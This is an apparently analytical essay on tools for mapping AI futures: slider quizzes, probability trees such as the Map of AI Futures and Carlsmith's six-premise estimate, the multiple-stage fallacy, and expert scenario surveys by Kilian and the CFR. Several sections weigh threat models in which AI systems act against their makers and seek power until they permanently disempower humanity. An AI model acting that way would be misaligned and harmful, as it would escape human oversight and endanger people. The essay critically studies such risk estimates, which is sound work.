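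Of the three tools, only the Hall has a published matching method. It uses cosine similarity, which compares two lists of numbers by their direction and ignores their size. For example, a user at (40, 20) and a future at (80, 40) have a similarity of 1, the maximum, because the two lists point the same way, even though the gaps between them add up to 60. The Hall finds the three influencers most similar to the visitor and uses them to set how high the visitor's portrait hangs. The portrait's horizontal position runs from fearful to hopeful.

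The Hall's match also includes age, gender and ethnicity. Moreira and colleagues included them because research suggests that people pay more attention to those who resemble them, and they hoped visitors would reflect more on the opinions they saw. So two visitors who write the same fears and hopes can get different neighbours because one is 25 and the other is 70. That is acceptable in a display meant to hold people's interest, but it would be misleading to present the result as a match of opinions alone.

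### What one position leaves out

A slider position is a single number, so it can't show how sure the person is. Suppose one person thinks AI is equally likely to stall or to surpass people at everything, and unlikely to end up in between, while another is certain that progress will be moderate. Both would naturally put the capability slider in the middle, so the tool gives them the same moderate future, even though the first person thinks it is the least likely outcome.

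Asking for probabilities would fix this, but it would make the quiz longer and harder. Ward's quiz takes about three minutes, according to *13 Possible AI Futures*. An easier fix would be to show the second-nearest future as well, with its distance, so users could see when the result was close.

### What sliders do to answers

Survey researchers have run many experiments on sliders, mostly to find out whether they can replace radio buttons, the small circles that respondents click to choose an answer. The researchers usually assign people at random to different versions of the same question.

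Slider quizzes vary in where the handle starts. *Where Should I Start* reports four web experiments with between 490 and 3,744 respondents. On 101-point scales (such as 0 to 100), significantly more people answered 25, 50, 75 or 100 when the handle began there. On scales with 7 or 21 points, the starting position made no consistent difference. The experiments also tested hiding the handle until the respondent clicked on the scale. This removes the suggested answer, but people then skipped more of the 101-point questions than of the questions with shorter scales.

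An untouched slider handle may mean "I agree with this position" or "I didn't answer". *Are Sliders Too Slick for Surveys* (Buskirk, Saunders and Michaud, 2015) reports an experiment in which 3,598 Americans answered 22 questions about their car insurance. People got either radio buttons or a slider whose handle started on the left, in the middle, on the right or outside the scale. The survey told slider users to click the handle if they agreed with its starting position, and it recorded no answer if they left it untouched. People whose handle started on the right left seven or eight of the 22 questions unanswered on average. On five-point scales, people whose handle started in the middle chose the middle answer about 85% less often than the other groups did. In a later summary, Buskirk suggests that very satisfied customers found the handle already at the top of the scale and pressed "next".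 Their answers then went missing, and the insurers' average scores fell.

Other software counts an untouched handle as an answer. In an experiment reported in *Sliders for the Smart* (Funke, Reips and Thomas, 2011), the handle started in the middle, and anyone who left it there was recorded as giving a middle rating. Even so, slider users gave fewer middle ratings than people with radio buttons, 10.5% compared with 15.8% for one product idea and 11.6% compared with 21% for another. Perhaps people felt that they had to move the handle. A starting position can therefore make an answer more or less common, and a quiz builder cannot correct for this without testing the actual quiz.

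Marks along the line attract answers too. Matejka, Glueck and colleagues (2016), in *The Effect of Visual Appearance on the Performance of Continuous Sliders*, ran an online experiment with 2,000 people and 250,000 trials. Each person rated 50 evenly spaced shades of grey, four times each, on a slider from white to black, so the ratings should have been spread fairly evenly. When the slider had five tick marks, the middle one drew more than 5.5 times as many answers as an even spread would give. Short, thin ticks attracted about as many answers as heavy ones. A slider with alternating light and dark bands gave people reference points with hardly more bias than a plain line.

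In a second task, people had to set the slider to a given percentage. When the slider didn't show its current value, they made small but consistent errors. On a slider labelled at every 25 points, people asked for 69 put the handle almost three points too low on average. People were most precise with a label that showed the current value as the handle moved, but this design was among the slowest, and in the grey-shade task it led people to choose round values such as 10%, 50% and 75%. Maineri, Bison and Luijkx (2019), in *Slider bars in multi-device web surveys*, also found more rounding when students at the University of Trento could see the number.

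People round less with sliders than when they type a number. In *Comparing slider scales to textboxes for survey responses*, Simas (2024) asked people 15 questions with answers from 0 to 100. Slider users gave an average of 11.09 different values, compared with 7.96 for people typing into a box. Slider users also gave higher answers. Nine of the questions asked what share of a political group supported a policy, which Simas could check against survey data, and slider answers were significantly more accurate on six of them. Part of this gain may come from sliders raising people's answers, since most people's guesses were too low. Only 60% of slider users passed an attention check that told them to leave one item alone, compared with 90% of text box users. An unusual number of slider users recorded a zero, possibly because they had touched the slider and could not undo it.

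In the Trento surveys, students using smartphones were more sensitive to the handle's starting position than other students, though they rounded less. In the car insurance survey, 17% of people who began on smartphones gave up, compared with 4% of those on computers, and this did not depend on whether they had sliders.

The evidence on whether sliders drive people away is mixed. Funke and colleagues found that about 5% of people with sliders quit during the experiment, compared with under 1% of people with radio buttons, and the effect was clear only among those without a degree. But they collected their data in December 2001 using slow-loading browser technology, so the result is weak evidence about web pages built today. Toepoel and Funke's *Sliders, visual analogue scales, or buttons* (2018) still found more unanswered questions with sliders than with buttons. Bosch, Revilla and colleagues'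 *Measurement Reliability, Validity, and Quality of Slider Versus Radio Button Scales* (2019), however, found that the two formats measured opinions about equally well in a randomly recruited panel in Norway.

Errors of a few points are a nuisance in a poll, but they can matter more in a quiz that returns a single winner. In the illustration above, the user set trust in AI to 60. At 55 the two futures tie, and at anything lower B wins. If a tick mark at 50 leads the user to stop there, the gaps become 50 for A and 40 for B, so the user gets B because of how the slider looks. A builder could test for such effects by randomizing the handle's starting position and checking whether it changes how often each future comes up.

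### Beliefs that are hard to hold together

Ward noticed how easily people hold beliefs that don't fit well together, and added a feature that points out tensions between a user's answers. One of Ward's examples is expecting AI to be extremely powerful but have no effect on society. Another is expecting AI to create abundance while destroying more jobs than it creates, although Ward accepts that this could happen.

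A tool could do this with simple rules, such as flagging anyone who sets capability above 80 and social change below 20. Fourteen sliders make 91 pairs, and the builder has to decide which of them conflict. Both of Ward's examples come close to futures on Ward's list. In "The Constrained Advance", AI keeps improving in laboratories while regulation and lawsuits hold back its use. In "The Prosperity Paradox", everyone becomes better off, but the work that gave their lives structure disappears. So a flag is more useful as a prompt to look for a third belief, such as strict regulation, that would reconcile the two answers than as a sign of a mistake.

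Large surveys often cannot show people when their own answers conflict. AI Impacts, for example, put its two main timing questions to different researchers. A quiz asks the same person every question, so it can show them a conflict while they are still thinking about it.

Ward says that the Framework predicts nothing and calls it "a mirror for your own thinking", valuable for the process of working through the questions. This describes the sliders well but fits the archetypes less well, because they contain claims that the user never made. For instance, someone whose answers match "The New Gilded Age" also reads that wages will stagnate and that political backlash will come too late. These predictions about the effects of concentrated wealth could be wrong even if the user is right about everything on the sliders. Visitors to the Map's start page are likewise offered a look at the future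 that their beliefs "imply", but the nearest match may include claims that don't follow from those beliefs. The difference matters to anyone who takes up Ward's suggestion of asking how exposed they would be if their beliefs turned out to be wrong.

### Visitors and samples

If a quiz stores its answers, its builder can look for patterns, such as whether people who expect fast progress also expect more unemployment, or whether students and investors are matched to different futures. Ward is openly interested in what people from different parts of society think. The stored answers would describe only the people who chose to take the quiz.

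Suppose 10% of adults expect AI to cause mass unemployment, and they are five times as likely as everyone else to take a quiz about AI. They would then make up about 36% of the quiz's visitors (50 out of every 140). Neither a million visitors nor weighting by age and sex would correct this, because people came to the quiz out of interest in AI. Visitors who arrive from a Hacker News post are also likely to know more about software than most people. Some people will take a quiz several times to see other endings, so there may be more results than people.

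Self-selected visitors are still useful for experiments. Buskirk and colleagues say that their respondents were not meant to represent the United States, and they didn't need to, because each was randomly assigned a slider. A quiz could likewise use its visitors to test whether a slider's starting position changes the results, but not to estimate what share of the country expects "The Plateau".

Moreira and colleagues recruited 330 Americans through Prolific, a website for paid studies, and matched them to the population by age, sex, ethnicity and political affiliation. They counted only participants who read the views of at least five influencers and passed three attention checks, one of which invited them to spend money on stopping AI from turning everyone into pineapples. Recruiting this way is much better than relying on passing visitors, although people who sign up for paid online studies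 may be more comfortable with technology than others of the same age and politics.

On average, participants rated their hope 0.8 points higher than their fear, on a scale from −10 to 10. People who knew little about AI were less hopeful than people who knew more. Men were less hopeful than women, the reverse of the pattern among Pew's AI experts. Losing jobs to AI was the most common theme among both the participants and the influencers. Moreira and colleagues conclude that the public fears AI getting out of control while the influencers stress regulation, "seemingly" to distract from their interest in making money from AI, though the data cannot establish that motive.

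The comparison is also uneven because participants had to write down a fear and a hope, while the researchers picked out the influencers' fears and hopes from interviews about their careers. An influencer whom nobody asked about fears may appear to have few. Participants voted on the pairs of statements after reading the influencers' views, which may have changed their own. With ten votes each, they cast at most 3,300 votes on 40 statements, so each statement came up about 165 times. Among the 117 participants under 38, each came up about 58 times, which is few for ranking 40 statements that may be close together.

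## The Map of AI Futures: multiplying probabilities along a tree

Swante Scholz built the *Map of AI Futures*, an interactive flowchart, as a personal project. It gives a probability to every future it shows, whereas a slider quiz matches each visitor to one ready-made future.

The Map of AI Futures is a flowchart in which white boxes hold questions and grey boxes hold intermediate states. Each path ends in a green, yellow or red box, for a good, ambiguous or existentially bad outcome. Every question has a slider for a conditional probability, the chance of an answer if events reach that question. The starting box holds 100%, which is divided at each question according to the sliders. Each box shows the total chance of reaching it, and charts show the totals for good, ambiguous and bad outcomes.

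### A path with four steps

Suppose that one path to catastrophe has four steps, and a user sets the sliders to 80%, 50%, 40% and 30%.

| Question | Slider for "yes" | Chance that events get past this question | Chance that they leave the path here |
|---|---|---|---|
| Does anyone build human-level AI? | 80% | 80% | 20% |
| Does it act against its makers' wishes? | 50% | 40% | 40% |
| Do people fail to stop it? | 40% | 16% | 24% |
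| Is the damage permanent? | 30% | 4.8% | 11.2% |

The path ends in catastrophe with a probability of 4.8%. The other 95.2% branches off to other parts of the tree at one of the four questions. Raising every slider by ten points more than doubles the path's probability of catastrophe, to 10.8%, and lowering every slider by ten points cuts it to 1.7%. Small errors in setting the sliders also compound, so if a user sets each one three points too low, the result is 3.6%, a quarter less than intended.

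Because the probabilities are multiplied, moving the slider with the lowest one changes the total more than moving any other by the same amount. Raising only the last answer by ten points would raise the total from 4.8% to 6.4%, while raising only the first by ten points would raise it to 5.4%. A user with limited time should therefore think hardest about the step that seems least likely.

Users can also click on a box to assume that events have reached it, and the page recalculates everything after that point. In the example, clicking on the third question shows a 12% chance of catastrophe, and clicking on the fourth shows 30%. This helps users check their answers, since someone who would be almost certain of disaster by the fourth question has set that question's slider too low.

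### The author's caveats and two users' complaints

Scholz, a self-described non-expert in AI, says the map is probably flawed and its results are "highly speculative". Scholz recommends using it to examine one's own assumptions and compare them with someone else's. The original plan included a way to compare two people's estimates on the page, a pooled forecast from all users, and more detail on risks that involve many AI systems, but Scholz ran out of time and energy and released the map without them. Anyone can copy the code and change the questions by editing a text file.

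One user reported that the map gave 8.9% for extinction, 1.1% for a good future and the rest for ambiguous ones. The user's own estimates were about 10% for extinction, 88% for utopia and 2% for anything in between. The two sets of estimates nearly agree on extinction but differ by 87 points on good futures. The user suspected that the map lacked some important paths. The user's answers may also have implied a gloomier future than the user had noticed, and we can't tell which explanation is right from the totals alone.

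Another user thought that a workable way of aligning AI with human aims would be much more likely if developers paused and then resumed than if they carried on, and wanted the tree to branch at that point. The same problem arises whenever two paths lead to the same question, because that question has only one slider. Suppose a user gives a pause a 30% chance, and gives alignment an 80% chance of success after a pause and 40% without one. The slider should be at the weighted average, 52%. If the user later raises the chance of a pause to 60%, the right setting becomes 64%, but the slider stays at 52% unless the user moves it.

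### Carlsmith's six premises

The best-known estimate of this kind predates the map. In *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (2021), Joseph Carlsmith, then at Open Philanthropy, a foundation that funds research on AI risk, split one route to catastrophe by 2070 into six premises, each of which assumes that all the earlier ones are true. The premises concern AI systems that outperform the best humans at tasks that bring power, such as science, strategy or persuasion, that make and carry out plans, and that understand how gaining power over people would help those plans.

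Open Philanthropy asked other people to review the report and give their own numbers. Among them were the researcher Leopold Aschenbrenner and the forecaster Daniel Kokotajlo. Later the company Good Judgment put the premises to superforecasters, and Carlsmith describes their answers in *Superforecasting the premises in “Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?”*

| By 2070 | Carlsmith | Superforecasters | Aschenbrenner | Kokotajlo |
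|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Building such systems is possible and affordable | 65% | 80% | 25% | 77% |
| 2. There are strong incentives to build them | 80% | 90% | 80% | 90% |
| 3. Safe ones are much harder to build than unsafe ones that still look attractive to use | 40% | 58% | 40% | 75% |
| 4. Some seek power in unintended ways and do over $1 trillion of damage | 65% | 25% | 65% | 90% |
| 5. This grows until it permanently disempowers nearly all of humanity | 40% | 5% | 20% | 95% |
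| 6. That is an existential catastrophe | 95% | 40% | 50% | 98% |
| The six multiplied | 5.1% | 0.2% | 0.5% | 44% |
| Overall estimate they gave | 5% | 1% | 0.5% | 65% |

Carlsmith gives reasons for each number. He has 20% doubt about incentives mostly because companies might get the same work done with collections of specialised systems that don't plan. He gives the fifth premise 40% because a trillion dollars of damage, about six times the cost of Hurricane Katrina, is still a long way from the end of human control.

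Carlsmith also treats the total as unstable. Low and high guesses for the premises gave totals from about 1% to 40%, and Carlsmith's central estimate moved between 1% and 10% depending on mood. In May 2022 Carlsmith raised the estimate to more than 10%. The reviewers' estimates varied much more. Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which has long warned about AI takeover, gave more than 77%. The philosopher David Thorstad gave 0.00002%, about one in five million, mainly because Thorstad put the third premise at 0.1% and the fifth at 0.5%.

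Some people prefer to give a range for each step, which makes the total a range too. Suppose there are three steps, and the right figure for each is equally likely to be 10% or 90%. The average for each step is 50%, and the three averages multiply to 12.5%. But there is a one-in-eight chance that all three are 90%, which makes the total 73%, and an even chance that at least two are 10%, which makes it under 1%. Bates's *‘Dissolving’ AI Risk* uses this reasoning to argue that the risk of catastrophe from out-of-control AI is more likely than not below 3%, with a best estimate of 1.6%. Someone who has to bet once, without learning more, should still use the average, but the spread matters if research could show which steps are the low ones.

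### Imagining that the earlier steps have happened

Multiplying the probabilities gives the right answer only if each one is conditional on the steps before it. Imagine 100 possible futures. AI systems escape their makers' control in 50 of them, governments respond badly to AI in 50, and both happen in 45. The chance of both is 45%, but someone who multiplies the two overall chances gets 25%. The correct calculation multiplies the 50% chance of escape by the 90% chance of a bad response in the futures where AI has escaped.

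Even professionals find it hard to estimate the probability of each stage given that the earlier ones have been passed. The standard example is the 2016 Republican nomination. In August 2015 the statistician Nate Silver listed six stages that Donald Trump would have to get through to win it, and gave him at most a 50% chance at each, or about 2% at most overall. By late March 2016 Trump had passed four of the six. Silver's numbers implied at most a 25% chance of passing the last two, but prediction markets put the nomination at about 75%. *Multiple stage fallacy* points out that a low estimate in advance may have been reasonable, and that the mistake was more likely in the later stages. A candidate who has passed four stages is stronger than the one Silver had in mind in August, but his figures for the last two seem to have been for the weaker candidate.

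The same thing could easily happen with Carlsmith's premises. To estimate the probability of the fifth, a forecaster has to picture a world in which AI systems have already done a trillion dollars of damage despite every test, law and warning. People in that world have shown that they handle AI badly. A forecaster who pictures today's regulators taking charge at that point will give too low a number. Carlsmith mentions this worry, which is one reason to be careful with the superforecasters' 5%.

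### Long chains and low totals

Eliezer Yudkowsky, one of the first people to write about the danger of AI takeover, named the problem the multiple-stage fallacy. Besides the difficulty of imagining earlier steps, he argues that people tend to avoid extreme probabilities, so each extra stage lowers the total even if the stage is nearly certain. Someone who never goes above 80% can't give a ten-step chain more than 11%, while 95% at each step would give 60%. People also forget that there may be other routes to the same result. For example, Trump won enough delegates at the fifth stage, so the convention fight that Silver had listed as the sixth never took place. Yudkowsky concludes that nobody should estimate probabilities this way.

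Yudkowsky's other example was the programmer Jeff Kaufman's estimate of the chance that cryonics, the freezing of dead people for later revival, will work. Kaufman (2016), in *Multiple Stage Fallacy?*, replied that his numbers had been conditional from the start, and that two examples are too few to show that a method usually fails. Businesses regularly estimate how many website visitors will buy something by multiplying the shares who get through each step, and Kaufman says this works much better than guessing the final figure directly. But he agrees that it is very hard to imagine the earlier steps as having happened, and that this is a reason to take such predictions less seriously. The website comparison is also limited because nobody can measure the steps toward the end of human control on past cases, as a business can with past customers.

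Carlsmith answers that short arguments are biased too. Someone who forecasts the conclusion in one or two steps can overlook how many things have to happen for it to be true. For example, researchers in the AI Impacts survey rated loss of control as a likelier cause of extinction than AI advances in general. Some events do need many things to happen, and a method that hides this isn't better just because it gives a higher probability. Carlsmith also accepts that catastrophe could come without all six premises being true, and would add a percentage point or two for this.

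To test for the bias, Carlsmith rewrote the argument with three premises, at 65%, 35% and 20%, which also multiply to about 5%. Another version reversed each premise to be about things going well, and gave about a 95% chance of avoiding catastrophe. The agreement doesn't show much, because Carlsmith had already worked with the six premises for a long time and deliberately kept the versions consistent. Carlsmith says that the exercise probably does little to remove the problem. A better test would be to give the three-premise and six-premise versions to two randomly chosen groups of people who had seen neither.

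The reviewers' answers are some evidence that multiplying a chain of probabilities gives a lower total than estimating the whole directly. Kokotajlo's overall estimate was 65%, but his premises multiplied to 44%. The superforecasters' overall estimate was 1%, five times their product. However, the superforecasters' figures are group medians, and the product of medians can differ from the median of the individual products. Most other reviewers' totals matched their products, apparently because they had done the multiplication, so it is unclear what they would have estimated otherwise.

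### More paths and higher totals

Listing many separate ways to reach the same outcome has the opposite effect, because their probabilities add. *Graphical representations of Paul Christiano's doom model* sets out how the AI safety researcher Paul Christiano reached a 46% chance that humanity will irreversibly mess up its future within ten years of building powerful AI. AI takeover contributes 22 percentage points, other extinction 9, and other mistakes during a time of rapid change, such as a permanent dystopia, 15.

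Adding the paths' probabilities is right if no two paths can both happen, or if the author counts any overlap only once, as Christiano does with "additional" extinction. But people find it hard to give a very small probability to a path they have just pictured, so listing many paths can make the total too high, which is the reverse of the multiple-stage fallacy. Ten paths at 3% each add up to 30%, while someone who has never thought about most of them might have said 5% for all ten together.

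Psychologists have studied how the layout of a tree affects people's estimates since the 1970s. In 1978 Baruch Fischhoff, Paul Slovic and Sarah Lichtenstein gave people a diagram of reasons why a car might fail to start, ending with a branch for "all other problems", and asked how often each was the cause. When they removed several major branches, the share for "all other problems" should have risen from about 8% to about 47%, because it now had to cover the missing ones. It rose to only about 14%. Car technicians also failed to notice how much was missing. People also gave a branch more weight when it was shown as two smaller ones.

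Amos Tversky and Derek Koehler found a similar effect in 1994. They asked students how likely it was that a randomly chosen death was from natural causes, and the average answer was 58%. Other students judged heart disease, cancer and other natural causes separately, and their answers added up to 73%. Naming the parts reminds people of cases they would otherwise have missed, but it can also lead them to give the parts too much probability. Researchers could work out or look up the right answers in these experiments, but they can't for a tree of AI futures, so its author can't tell whether a longer list has corrected an omission or inflated the total.

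*We made a map of the doom debate* (Herrington, 2026) describes a newer tree in which users set the probabilities. A team led by Sean Herrington built it at AI Safety Camp, a research programme. While dividing up the possibilities, the team noticed that they had been assuming that dangerous AI systems want to cause harm. They had hardly considered well-meaning AI that makes a terrible mistake, and after naming this possibility they came to think it significantly more likely. They may have found a real gap in their thinking, but the car experiment would lead us to expect a similar increase for any new branch, whether or not it deserved the extra weight.

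The choice of which outcome to break into steps matters just as much. Carlsmith's chain lists what has to go wrong, so doubting any step lowers the estimated risk of catastrophe. Soares argued in a review of the report that the argument for survival is the one that needs many things to be true. If survival needs five things to go right and each has an 80% chance given the ones before, the chance of survival is about 33% and the risk is about 67%. If catastrophe instead needed five steps with the same 80% chances, the risk would be about 33%.

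### Whether any tree has all the paths

Herrington's team tried to cover every possible future by dividing them in two at each branch, such as futures where AI makes a catastrophe more likely and futures where it does not, or danger from a single AI and danger from several. As a result, some of the splits don't help people think. Readers complained that the tree has a branch for whether the AI has an internal model of the harm it causes, but leaves out how fast AI will advance, whether present safety methods will keep working, and whether governments will take extinction risk seriously.

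Other authors list futures by name, which makes each one easier to picture but may leave some out. *60+ Possible Futures* asks readers to send in any missing scenario that its author would give at least a 0.01% chance. A tree built from a named list needs an "other" branch, and the car experiment suggests that people will set that branch's probability too low. Kaufman's first cryonics estimate had the opposite fault, because its many entries for "other" problems together made up a 75% chance of failure.

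### The step at which two people part

Public figures often give a single number for the risk from AI. Axios' *Here's how AI could kill us all* (2026) quotes Elon Musk at around 20%, Anthropic's Dario Amodei at 10% to 25%, and the AI safety scientist Roman Yampolskiy at 99.99%. Geoffrey Hinton, one of the inventors of modern AI, says 10% to 20% and calls such figures a wild guess. They don't all mean the same thing by "doom", so two people who both say 20% may be estimating the chances of different outcomes.

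A tree shows where people disagree. Carlsmith's total is about ten times Aschenbrenner's, but the two gave identical numbers for the second, third and fourth premises. They differ on when AI arrives (by a factor of 2.6), whether AI systems that misbehave end up in control (2), and whether that would be a catastrophe (1.9), and these factors multiply to about ten. Aschenbrenner thought the values of such systems would probably be only slightly off, and might even be better than human values. More research on the difficulty of training AI would not reduce the tenfold difference unless it also changed one of the three estimates on which they differ.

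The superforecasters disagreed with Carlsmith mainly about whether a trillion dollars of damage would grow into the loss of human control. They gave this a 5% chance, and Carlsmith gave it 40%. They were more worried than Carlsmith about the first three premises, which they judged 42% likely to all hold, against his 21%. Their estimates of the chance of a trillion dollars of damage were close, at about 10% and 14%. From the totals alone, 1% for the superforecasters and 5% for Carlsmith, a reader might have wrongly guessed that the superforecasters doubted that AI would become dangerous.

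Herrington's tool does this comparison automatically. For each question, it shows how much each person's total would change if they accepted the other's answer. The two changes are seldom equal. If Carlsmith accepted the superforecasters' 5% on the fifth premise, Carlsmith's total would fall from 5.1% to 0.6%. If the superforecasters accepted Carlsmith's 40%, their multiplied total would rise only from 0.2% to 1.7%. Accepting the other's answer can also widen the gap. If Carlsmith accepted the superforecasters' 58% on the third premise, Carlsmith's total would rise to 7.4%, further from theirs. The tool includes ready-made answers for some well-known people, but an AI produced these from their public statements, and none of them has endorsed the results.

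Finding the step where the two sides disagree does not settle the disagreement. Carlsmith read the superforecasters' arguments and moved only somewhat towards their view, partly because their record on questions decades away is unproven, and partly because whether AI control would be a catastrophe is as much a matter of ethics as of forecasting. The fifth premise forecasts what would follow a disaster that has never happened. Both sides give that disaster a similar chance, so even if it happened, they would still have most of their reasons to disagree about what comes next.

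## Expert ratings used to build a set of scenarios

Building a probability tree requires a number for every branch, but researchers who want to help planners prepare often ask experts for looser judgments, such as ratings of how likely or harmful each feature of the future would be. They use the answers to lay out several futures side by side. Kyle Kilian did this as a graduate student, using general morphological analysis. The Council on Foreign Relations (CFR), a US think tank and membership organisation, used two sliders. Both projects draw on a whole group's answers, unlike slider quizzes.

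### How 27 futures become 17

General morphological analysis splits a problem into dimensions and lists a few possible conditions for each. A future combines one condition from each dimension. For example, the dimensions could be how fast AI advances (slowly, moderately or fast), what form it takes (specialised tools, a network of interacting systems, or a single general agent) and who can build it (almost anyone, several companies, or one lab). These give 3 × 3 × 3 = 27 futures.

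The analyst then compares the conditions in pairs and rejects the pairs that can't occur together. In this example, "fast" means that a system about as capable as a person improves itself into something far more capable within days.

| Rejected pair | Reason | Futures removed | Futures left |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fast, specialised tools | Only a general system could improve itself like this | 3 | 24 |
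| Network, one lab | The network links systems from many makers | 3 | 21 |
| Fast, almost anyone | Others have no time to catch up | 2 | 19 |
| Slow, one lab | Rivals have decades to catch up | 2 | 17 |

The last two rejections remove only two futures each because an earlier one had already removed the third.

Ritchey (2022), in *General Morphological Analysis*, separates logical contradictions, like those in the top two rows, from combinations that are only very implausible in practice, like those in the bottom two. Judgements about what is implausible are easier to dispute. For example, an analyst who thinks thieves could steal a powerful system and publish it within days would keep the futures in which AI advances fast and almost anyone can build it. Ritchey advises analysts to stay open to combinations that look absurd at first, since part of the method's purpose is to find them.

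Checking pairs saves no work here, because there are 27 futures and 27 pairs. With seven dimensions of six conditions each, there are 279,936 futures but only 756 pairs, and Ritchey says the check typically removes 90% or even 99% of the futures. Some researchers grade the pairs instead of just accepting or rejecting them. *Projections of Earth's technosphere* (2024), a study of which signs of Earth's future technology might be visible from space, scored each pair's consistency from 0 to 3 and dropped any pair below 2, which left three futures.

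### Kilian's survey and its four scenarios

*Examining The Differential Risk from High-Level Artificial Intelligence* (Kilian, Ventura and Bailey, 2022) applies morphological analysis to advanced AI. Its 14 dimensions, including speed, governance and the main safety problem, have three or four conditions each, which gives 15,116,544 possible futures. A small group usually makes the judgements in a morphological analysis, but Kilian and colleagues used a survey because experts on AI disagree so much. They recruited people from universities, AI companies, defence and intelligence, and online forums about AI safety. They received 79 responses on how likely each condition was and 42 on its impact, rated from most beneficial to most harmful. Many experts found impact hard to judge. In a reply to a comment on *AI Alternative Futures*, a call for participants, Kilian admitted that the survey was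 "rather ambiguous".

On a scale from 0 to 1, respondents gave the highest impact ratings to a fast takeoff (0.88), an AI arms race (0.86) and AI systems that seek influence (0.84). They rated the likelihood of influence-seeking systems at 0.65, which was higher than Kilian and colleagues had expected. They rated a fast takeoff less likely (0.45), and considered development by leading companies in several countries (0.66) more likely than development confined to one lab or government programme (0.38). Kilian and colleagues interpret these ratings as a move away from the older idea that one group would suddenly create a superhuman system. The respondents answered before ChatGPT came out, so their views may have changed since.

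The analysis ended with four scenarios.

| Scenario | Advanced AI arrives | Who develops it | Main danger |
|---|---|---|---|
| Balancing Act | After about 2062 | Individuals or small groups, as countries turn inward | Misuse, especially cyberattacks |
| Accelerating Change | 2042–2062 | Giant companies in competing countries | Change that outpaces institutions |
| Shadow Intelligent Networks | 2042–2062 | Many makers, whose systems adapt to one another | Systems with goals nobody intended |
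| Emergence | Before 2042 | A secretive programme in Asia, during an arms race | Systems that seek power |

Kilian and colleagues rate Emergence as the least likely of the four and the most consequential.

The scenarios depend heavily on how the team combined the ratings. They gave each pair of conditions the average of its two scores. Human-level general AI had a likelihood of 0.51 and a competitive takeoff had 0.55, so the pair got 0.53. That makes the two together more likely than human-level AI alone, which is impossible for probabilities. Kilian had noted in *Scenario Mapping Advanced AI Risk*, an earlier call for participants, that the tool could use conditional probabilities instead. But respondents would have had to judge hundreds of pairs, and few would finish.

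The consistency check also seems to have done very little. Kilian and colleagues kept 1,120 pairs of conditions, but the 46 conditions in their ratings table can form only 981 pairs across different dimensions. Adding three superintelligence conditions from the paper's appendix brings the total to 1,119, almost exactly the number they kept. The check therefore probably removed pairs from the same dimension, such as a fast and a slow takeoff, and hardly any of the combinations that a workshop would have argued about.

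Next, the team used k-means, an algorithm that sorts points into a chosen number of groups so that each point lies close to the average of its group. The algorithm grouped pairs with similar scores, but similar scores don't mean that the conditions fit together. Accelerating Change, for instance, combines fierce competition between countries with fairly good safety standards. Kilian and colleagues see such unexpected combinations as a strength of the method. They could be a strength, but without a strict check on the pairs, nobody can tell whether a combination is a neglected possibility or an accident of the scoring. The user of k-means also chooses the number of groups, so the figure of four main futures didn't come from the survey.

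### Two sliders and four worlds

CFR surveyed its members and members of partner institutes around the world between April 30 and June 16, 2026. It received 362 responses, 237 of them complete. The questionnaire, CFR's *AI and the Next Global Order*, begins with two sliders from 0 to 100 about the world in 2035. The slider for capabilities runs from two or three actors able to build the most advanced ("frontier") AI systems to dozens. The slider for governance runs from common, enforced rules in all major countries to a competing framework in each one. Respondents also rated their confidence in both answers. Together, the sliders define four worlds, which respondents ranked by how much each would stabilise or destabilise international order.

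| | A few actors can build frontier AI | Dozens can |
|---|---|---|
| Countries share rules | Regulated Bipolarity | Inclusive Governance |
| Countries have competing rules | Contested Hegemony | Fragmented Multipolarity |

In *How Experts Think AI Will Change the Global Balance of Power*, Brandt and Segal report that more than 80% of respondents expected little coherence in governance, with a median answer of 29 on a scale where 100 means full coherence. On capabilities the experts split, with 46% expecting concentration and 54% expecting diffusion. The average capability answer would have fallen near the middle, but only 10% of respondents placed the slider between 40 and 60. Together, the governance and capability figures imply that at least 26% of respondents expected Contested Hegemony and at least 34% expected Fragmented Multipolarity.

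CFR suggests that the split comes from two views of AI progress. One is that bigger models trained on more data will keep getting better, which would keep frontier AI too expensive for all but a few to build. The other is that new algorithms or chips will make it cheap enough for many more. Brandt and Segal add that people may have understood "diffusion" differently. Respondents aged 65 and over were much less likely to expect concentration (32%) than those aged 35 to 49 (61%) or 50 to 64 (53%). Leaving out the oldest group would turn the small majority for diffusion into a 57% majority for concentration.

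The experts agreed much more about institutions and power:

- Only 5% expected domestic institutions, such as courts and regulators, to keep pace with AI.
- Three-quarters expected actors other than states to gain leverage, and almost 70% expected AI labs and large technology firms to gain the most.
- Most (68%) expected advanced economies or a small number of private actors to capture most of the productivity gains.
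- If a binding international agreement on AI does emerge, the most common guess was that a deal between the United States and China would drive it.

According to CFR's summary, almost all the experts think governments are failing to keep pace. The question was about how well institutions will have kept up by 2035, so the 5% is a forecast, though people who expect failure by then probably see signs of it now.

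CFR also asked how seven events would change people's estimates if they happened within three years. More than 65% thought a major open-source release would spread frontier capabilities, and over 60% thought the nationalisation of a leading lab would concentrate them. Over 70% said a serious AI accident would make governance more coherent. In its takeaways, CFR presents this as a majority calling an accident "the most likely trigger for change", but it didn't ask respondents which trigger was most likely. Over 70% also said a binding treaty would make governance more coherent, which is close to true by definition.

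### What each method keeps and loses

CFR's sliders make disagreement visible because each respondent becomes a point on a chart. Kilian's averages hide it.

CFR's two axes make its scenarios clear but leave out everything else. They put a future in which two companies firmly control AI at the same point as one in which both have lost control of it, as long as the rules are equally fragmented. Kilian's dimensions distinguish these futures because they include technical safety and the speed of change.

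*Adapting Scenario Planning to Create an Expectation for Surprises* (Derbyshire, Dhami and colleagues, 2025) describes the standard form of scenario planning, in which participants build four scenarios from the two factors they judge most uncertain and most important. CFR's respondents mostly agreed on governance, so the governance axis separates few of them. It may still be worth keeping, because planners are unlikely to question on their own an expectation that nearly everyone shares.

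Neither method explains how the world gets from the present to the future it describes. Abdelwahed, Espasa and Meneguzzi (2026) point out in *Polyscene* that morphological analysis produces an end state, not a sequence of events. CFR's questions about seven events provide a little of this information.

Both results also reflect the professions of the people who answered. Of the CFR respondents who gave their background, 28% worked mainly in international relations or security and 17% in AI or computer science research, while 84% were based in North America and 41% were at least 65. Nearly three-quarters said they were familiar with international relations, compared with 39% for technical developments in AI. The respondents agreed about governance, which many of them study, and split over technology. Kilian recruited mostly people who work on AI risk, and they rated misaligned goals and system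 failures among the likeliest conditions, at 0.74 each. Each group may be right about the problem it knows best, but people whose work trains them to look for that problem would give the same answers even if they were wrong.

### Plausible and probable

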